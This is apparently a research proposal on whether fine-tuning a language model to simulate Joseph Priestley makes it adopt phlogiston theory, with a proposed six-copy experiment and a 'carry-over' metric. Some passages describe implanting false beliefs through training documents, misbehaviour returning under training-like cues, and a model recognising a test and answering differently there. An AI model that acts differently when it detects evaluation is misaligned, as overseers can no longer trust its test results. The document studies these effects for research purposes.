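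Character training alters the weights, so it could produce a lasting change, but the published tests can't separate its effect from the prompt's. They do suggest that the change spreads within the role. Half of each persona's statements came from outside the persona's field, and the models used 70% of the era-believed claims when a later question depended on them. A model trained to play Priestley might likewise apply phlogiston theory to a blast furnace that never came up in training, though whether the model would still do so without the prompt is unknown.

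Training on bad medical advice raised the scores of false statements about atrocities, an unrelated subject, but raised those of false statements about capitals and mountains by only 0.01. A change can evidently last and spread to distant subjects without affecting everything the model knows. It may spread to what a certain kind of character would say, rather than across a field of knowledge.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note about a model and its own default character, describes the experiment that comes closest to removing the prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes some false claim, and that the claim is false. They then questioned the model under several conditions, including with a prompt that said it was Qwen3, with one that said it was Claude, and with no prompt.

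For most of the harmless claims, such as an error about the biochemistry of lipoic acid, the model asserted the falsehood more often when the prompt said it was Qwen3 or told it to play Qwen3. It did so less often when the claim could hurt someone, such as one about when a poisonous nickel compound forms. When the researchers put some of the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, the model learned what Qwen3 supposedly believed but did not assert it as true.

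Training changed the model's weights, so the effect was lasting, but the model expressed the false belief mostly when a prompt named the character who held it. A historian's account of Priestley has a similar form, since it explains what he believed and adds that he was wrong. Training on such accounts might therefore teach a model his errors but mostly confine them to his persona.

The separation failed for one claim. After training on documents saying that Qwen3 thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from space, the model asserted that the wall is visible as often when told it was Claude as when told it was Qwen3. This is a famous misconception that must have appeared many times in the model's earlier training data. Phlogiston is closer to this case than to an obscure mistake about lipoic acid, because old chemistry books present it as fact.

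## A test that measures faithfulness and adoption together

Nobody knows whether a model trained on Priestley would assert his errors only when playing him, as Qwen3 mostly did with lipoic acid, or everywhere, as it did with the Great Wall. Finding out would require measuring both how well the model reasons as Priestley and what it treats as true when it isn't playing him. Studies of anachronism, such as *Chronologic*, score only the simulation, not the model's own beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues tested beliefs but hardly scored the reasoning. To check that a model had taken on a persona's worldview, they asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the replies from 0 to 100 for staying in character. Fine-tuned models averaged 86.8 and prompted ones 59.0, but a model playing Darwin could score that high and still make mistakes in reasoning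 that Darwin wouldn't have made, such as misclassifying a barnacle.

No published study seems to have measured both faithfulness and adoption for an outdated scientific theory. The experiment proposed below combines methods that researchers have already used separately. Education researchers have come closest to running parts of it.

### Lessons from simulated students

Trainee teachers can practise on simulated students if these make the mistakes real students make. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on worked algebra solutions containing a typical mistake. For example, a student solving 3(x + 3) = 15 might multiply only the x by 3, write 3x + 3 = 15, and get x = 4 instead of 2. The researchers measured how often a model reproduced the mistake where it applied, and how often it still solved other kinds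 of problem correctly.

As the models learned a single mistake, they got worse at problems where it didn't apply. Adding correct solutions to the training, in some cases only one for every four faulty ones, largely reversed this decline without weakening the models' ability to reproduce the mistake. When the models learned ten different mistakes together, the correct solutions weren't needed, and overall accuracy rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on several kinds of error helps a model tell faulty reasoning from sound reasoning.

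This is some evidence that a model can learn to reason wrongly on request without losing the ability to answer correctly. But each mistake is a single faulty step rather than a connected theory, and the models had just been trained on 2,000 correct solutions for each type of problem. The accuracy score also counts all wrong answers alike, so it can't distinguish a model that has adopted the mistake from one that has become worse at algebra.

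The worked steps were essential. Models trained only on the wrong final answers reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time. A model trained only on Priestley's conclusions might likewise fail to learn how he reached them, so the training answers in a phlogiston experiment should include his reasoning.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tests how simulated students respond to correction. A good simulation should change its answer when the teacher addresses the student's actual misunderstanding, and usually keep it otherwise. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the right answer 91% of the time when the feedback addressed the misunderstanding, 89% when it addressed a different one, and 73% when the teacher said only that the answer was wrong. The prompt never told the models what the student had misunderstood,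 which made the task harder, but they seem to have just solved the problem again whenever anyone objected. A model with this fault, asked to simulate Priestley, would give up phlogiston whenever a user confidently disagreed.

Do and colleagues score selectivity as the rate of switching after relevant feedback minus the average rate after the other two kinds. Llama scores 0.10 (0.91 minus 0.81). Fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's score by 0.555 on the same problems. But they measured only answers, so nobody knows what the training did to the model's own arithmetic.

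### Six copies of one model

The phlogiston experiment needs a model with open weights, such as Llama 3.3 70B, because truth probes read activations. Researchers would make six copies of it:

- one that plays the Priestley of late 1775 because a prompt tells it to;
- one fine-tuned on answers in his voice, with the reasoning written out;
- one fine-tuned on the same answers mixed with ordinary modern chemistry;
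- one given character training, which adds his values and self-description to those answers;
- one trained on documents that present phlogiston theory as fact, with no persona;
- one left untouched.

The fifth copy is trained on documents intended to make it adopt the outdated worldview. Slocum and colleagues have shown that documents of this kind can change what a model treats as true. If the test finds no change even in this copy, finding none in the others doesn't show that they are unchanged.

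The prompted copy has the same weights as the untouched one, so if prompting alone made it simulate Priestley faithfully, that would refute the claim that faithful simulation requires lasting adoption. The test also includes trained copies because prompting may not be enough, and because they test the narrower claim about models that have to learn the theory in training.

During training, a prompt should give Priestley's name and the date without explaining phlogiston. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, give a reason to expect such a prompt to help contain what the model learns. They trained 120 copies of two small models to adopt habits such as mentioning goblins in their answers, each under one of 15 prompts. The more the model's activations under the training prompt differed from those under its default prompt, the more the habit was confined to the training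 prompt. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The study tested behaviours, and beliefs may spread differently.

Zhao and colleagues also found that an earlier round of training under the default prompt made habits learned later spread further, so every copy should start from the same weights. Each copy should get the same amount of training too, as when Sturgeon and colleagues compared a model trained to be Ada Lovelace with one trained on the same number of examples of bad medical advice.

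### The missing model of 1775

A model trained only on text up to 1775 would be a useful reference for faithfulness, but nobody seems to have built one, and there may not be enough text to do so. Most of the text that Luo and colleagues collected for TypewriterLM dates from the nineteenth century, and Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of it.

Researchers could instead run a smaller parallel experiment with talkie-1930. In 1930 many geologists rejected continental drift, and some explained the matching fossils of Brazil and Africa by a land bridge that had since sunk. Researchers could have a modern model play such a geologist, then ask both models what a drill would bring up from the floor of the South Atlantic. A believer in the land bridge should expect the remains of a continent, while a geologist today would expect basalt much younger than the continents.

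Modern text has leaked into talkie-1930's training data, so the researchers would have to check whether that data presented continental drift as accepted fact. Luo and colleagues describe a suitable method, which measures the probability that models assign to descriptions of historical events. Models trained only on period text assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoff, while the modern Llama 3.1 8B showed little difference. If talkie-1930 assigned sentences about a spreading sea floor the same probability as sentences about the geology of the 1920s, it would be a poor reference.

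*Time Machine Experiments* points out that every available model differs from a period-only model in more than its cutoff. Even talkie's modern twin learned from web pages instead of books and newspapers. If the two geologists disagreed, that wouldn't show which was more faithful, so historians would have to score both.

### An experiment with mint and rust

To test reasoning, the questions must concern experiments the model can't have read about. Suppose damp iron filings rust in a sealed jar until a candle will no longer burn in the remaining air. If a sprig of mint then grows in that air for a week, in sunlight, will a candle burn there again?

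Priestley should expect it to. In his theory, rusting iron gives phlogiston to the air, just as a candle does, and plants take it away. A modern chemist should expect the mint to do very little. Plants make oxygen with the help of carbon dioxide, which a burning candle supplies and rusting iron doesn't. A persona that predicts failure is therefore probably using modern chemistry, whatever words it uses. (Historians would first have to search Priestley's papers and the model's training text, if it is available, for any record of this experiment.)

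The persona should also explain its prediction, say how sure it is, and respond when told that the mint failed. Priestley could stay within phlogiston theory and blame the sprig, repeat the trial with another plant, or suspect that rust spoils air in some further way. Historians may reasonably disagree about which he would choose.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), which tests models on questions from the Chinese imperial examinations, describes a way to make such judgements more consistent. Historians drafted scoring criteria for each question, revised many of them after seeing real answers, and checked one another's work. In the phlogiston experiment, historians should score the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Other historians should write some of the answers as Priestley, because a score of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what a specialist would get.

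Few people know Priestley well enough to score the answers, and they won't want to read thousands of them. An AI judge could score most answers if historians checked a sample. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled some of the AI judges' decisions without seeing the original labels or the models' names, and the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The same may not hold for phlogiston, because a judge trained on modern chemistry might prefer answers that lean towards the modern view.

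To test whether a persona changes its mind when it should, we could compare Priestley with his friend Richard Kirwan, who defended phlogiston until 1791. Kirwan wrote that year that he had "now given up Stahl's system of phlogiston", according to *Richard Kirwan a [united] Irish man of science in Europe* (2024), which attributes the change to the French chemists' arguments. Given the same arguments, a simulated Kirwan should eventually give up phlogiston, while a simulated Priestley should keep defending it. If both give it up immediately, the model is probably answering from its own view. Because the outcome is in the history books, the historians should pay more attention to the reasons each persona gives than to whether it changes its mind.

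### Calculating carry-over

For adoption, researchers would read the same statements before and after training, in fresh conversations with no persona prompt. *Carry-over* is the change for era-believed statements, Priestley's own mistakes, minus the change for era-false ones:

carry-over = (after − before, era-believed) − (after − before, era-false).

Sturgeon and colleagues used the same subtraction, but with the persona prompt on.

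The example in the table uses invented average probe scores for one fine-tuned copy, on the calibrated scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). It separates translatable claims from those bound to the old vocabulary.

| Statements (invented scores) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed, translatable | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 |
| Era-false, translatable | 0.22 | 0.28 | +0.06 |
| Era-believed, bound | 0.36 | 0.61 | +0.25 |
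| Era-false, bound | 0.24 | 0.31 | +0.07 |

Carry-over is 0.08 − 0.06 = 0.02 for the translatable claims and 0.25 − 0.07 = 0.18 for the bound claims. The model seems to have picked up Priestley's way of talking about phlogiston but hardly changed its view of what happens when iron rusts. Averaging the two figures gives 0.10, which hides this difference and looks like modest adoption of his chemistry.

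Scoring bound claims this way also avoids having to label them true or false, because the subtraction uses only Priestley's verdict. For example, he would have accepted "phlogiston leaves the burning candle" and rejected "a burning candle draws phlogiston out of the air".

The same calculation works for behaviour, using the share of tasks in which a model relies on a statement. Researchers should also report the change for each kind of statement. If both kinds rose by 0.30, carry-over would be zero, but the model would be unsuitable for teaching chemistry.

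### A false theory nobody ever held

Phlogiston may carry over more easily than other false theories because old books in the model's training data support it. An invented theory would help test this. Suppose water contains a substance called velane, which passes into solids and loosens them, and water without velane cannot dissolve anything. A believer would expect water that has dissolved all the salt it can to dissolve no sugar. In fact, it will still dissolve a good deal of sugar.

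Researchers would train another copy as a chemist who believes in velane and calculate carry-over in the same way. This chemist's books weren't in the model's earlier training data, so it can't rely on a character it has already learned. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the right answers, so there is less need for historians. If the model became good at reasoning with velane and showed almost no carry-over, that would be evidence against the narrower claim about training, even before anyone had scored the Priestley simulation.

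Inventing a good theory takes care. Zheng, Shao and colleagues wrote a consistent set of imaginary events for 2030 to 2035 in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026), and had to correct about 35% of the people, places and other items by hand. They also avoided contradicting what models already know. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on altered versions of very familiar facts, it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. Velane theory therefore has to clash with modern chemistry about as much as phlogiston does. Otherwise a difference in carry-over between the two theories might reflect only the size of the clash.

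Another control uses a superseded theory that people still rely on, such as Newtonian mechanics. A model trained to play a physicist of 1850 will use Newton's laws to calculate how a stone falls, but a modern engineer would too, so that answer isn't evidence of adoption. Relativity matters for a navigation satellite, whose clock gains about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground. If the trained model says in a neutral context that the two clocks must agree, it has adopted the older view. If the scoring also counts the falling-stone answer as adoption, it is wrong, and its results for phlogiston may contain the same error.

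Questions about other sciences would show how far a change had spread. "Saturn is the outermost planet" has nothing to do with combustion, but an astronomer in 1775 would have accepted it, because nobody knew about Uranus until 1781. A chemistry tutor that agreed with it might have adopted other beliefs from Priestley's time along with his theory. If the tutor also got capital cities wrong, training had probably damaged its knowledge more generally.

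### What each result would show

Before starting, the researchers should decide what counts as high faithfulness and near-zero carry-over. For example, they might require a persona to score within the range of historians writing as Priestley and to show less than a tenth of the carry-over found in the deliberately converted copy. The table applies to the trained copies.

| Faithfulness | Carry-over | What it would show |
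|---|---|---|
| High | Near zero | A model can simulate Priestley this well without adopting his chemistry |
| High | Clearly positive | This training produced both, though another method might not |
| High | Positive for bound claims only | The model kept Priestley's vocabulary, and perhaps little else |
| High | Near zero in plain conversations, positive after certain cues | The model adopted his chemistry in some contexts |
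| Low | Near zero | Nothing about the argument, since the model never learned to reason as he did |
| Low | Clearly positive | The model absorbed his errors without his reasoning |

One clear case of high faithfulness with carry-over near zero would refute the claim that adoption is necessary, because that claim covers every faithful simulation. A defender could still object that the historians' questions were too easy or that the probes missed something. Both objections would be fair, and researchers could answer them with harder questions or better probes.

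Proving the claim is much harder. Suppose researchers trained copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 answers, and faithfulness and carry-over rose together. More training changes the weights more, which could improve the persona and disturb the model's own answers about chemistry without either causing the other. If the copy trained on mixed examples played Priestley just as well with much less carry-over, the correlation would reflect the choice of training data.

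Zhao and colleagues tested another method that could separate faithful simulation from adoption. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model for drifting from a reference persona, and a habit that would otherwise have spread stayed confined to the prompt it was trained with. Researchers could use the default assistant as the reference, but they would need to keep the test questions out of the penalty to avoid simply training the model to pass the test.

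### Plausible falsehoods, hidden cues and suspicious models

In the invented example, the era-believed statements scored higher than the era-false ones even before training. Real lists would probably have the same gap, and since training implants plausible falsehoods more easily than implausible ones, some carry-over could come from plausibility alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing statements to which the model assigned equal probability before training. They should also include a copy of the model trained on refutations of Priestley's claims, to check for the effect of familiarity.

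Outdated beliefs might return only when a prompt resembles the training, as bad behaviour did in *Conditional misalignment*, so testing the model in one neutral context isn't enough. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* suggests a way to choose the test prompts. Researchers could write a hundred prompts that don't ask for Priestley, some of them in old-fashioned English, and test the model on those that produce activations most similar to the training prompt's.

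The copy without fine-tuning should answer the same prompts, because any model might give an old-fashioned answer to an old-fashioned question. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison with cues such as "You are an AI assistant in simulation mode." Before fine-tuning, the cues did not change how often the model misbehaved, so the increase they found afterwards must have depended on the training.

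A model might also recognise the test. A bare question about whether rusting iron gives up some of its own material looks like an exam, and the model might answer with textbook chemistry that it wouldn't use elsewhere. A practical task is less obviously a test, such as a museum's request for advice about a rusting sword in a sealed display case. A model using modern chemistry would suggest watching the oxygen level and keeping the case dry, while one that had adopted Priestley's view might recommend a filter to catch whatever the iron gives off.
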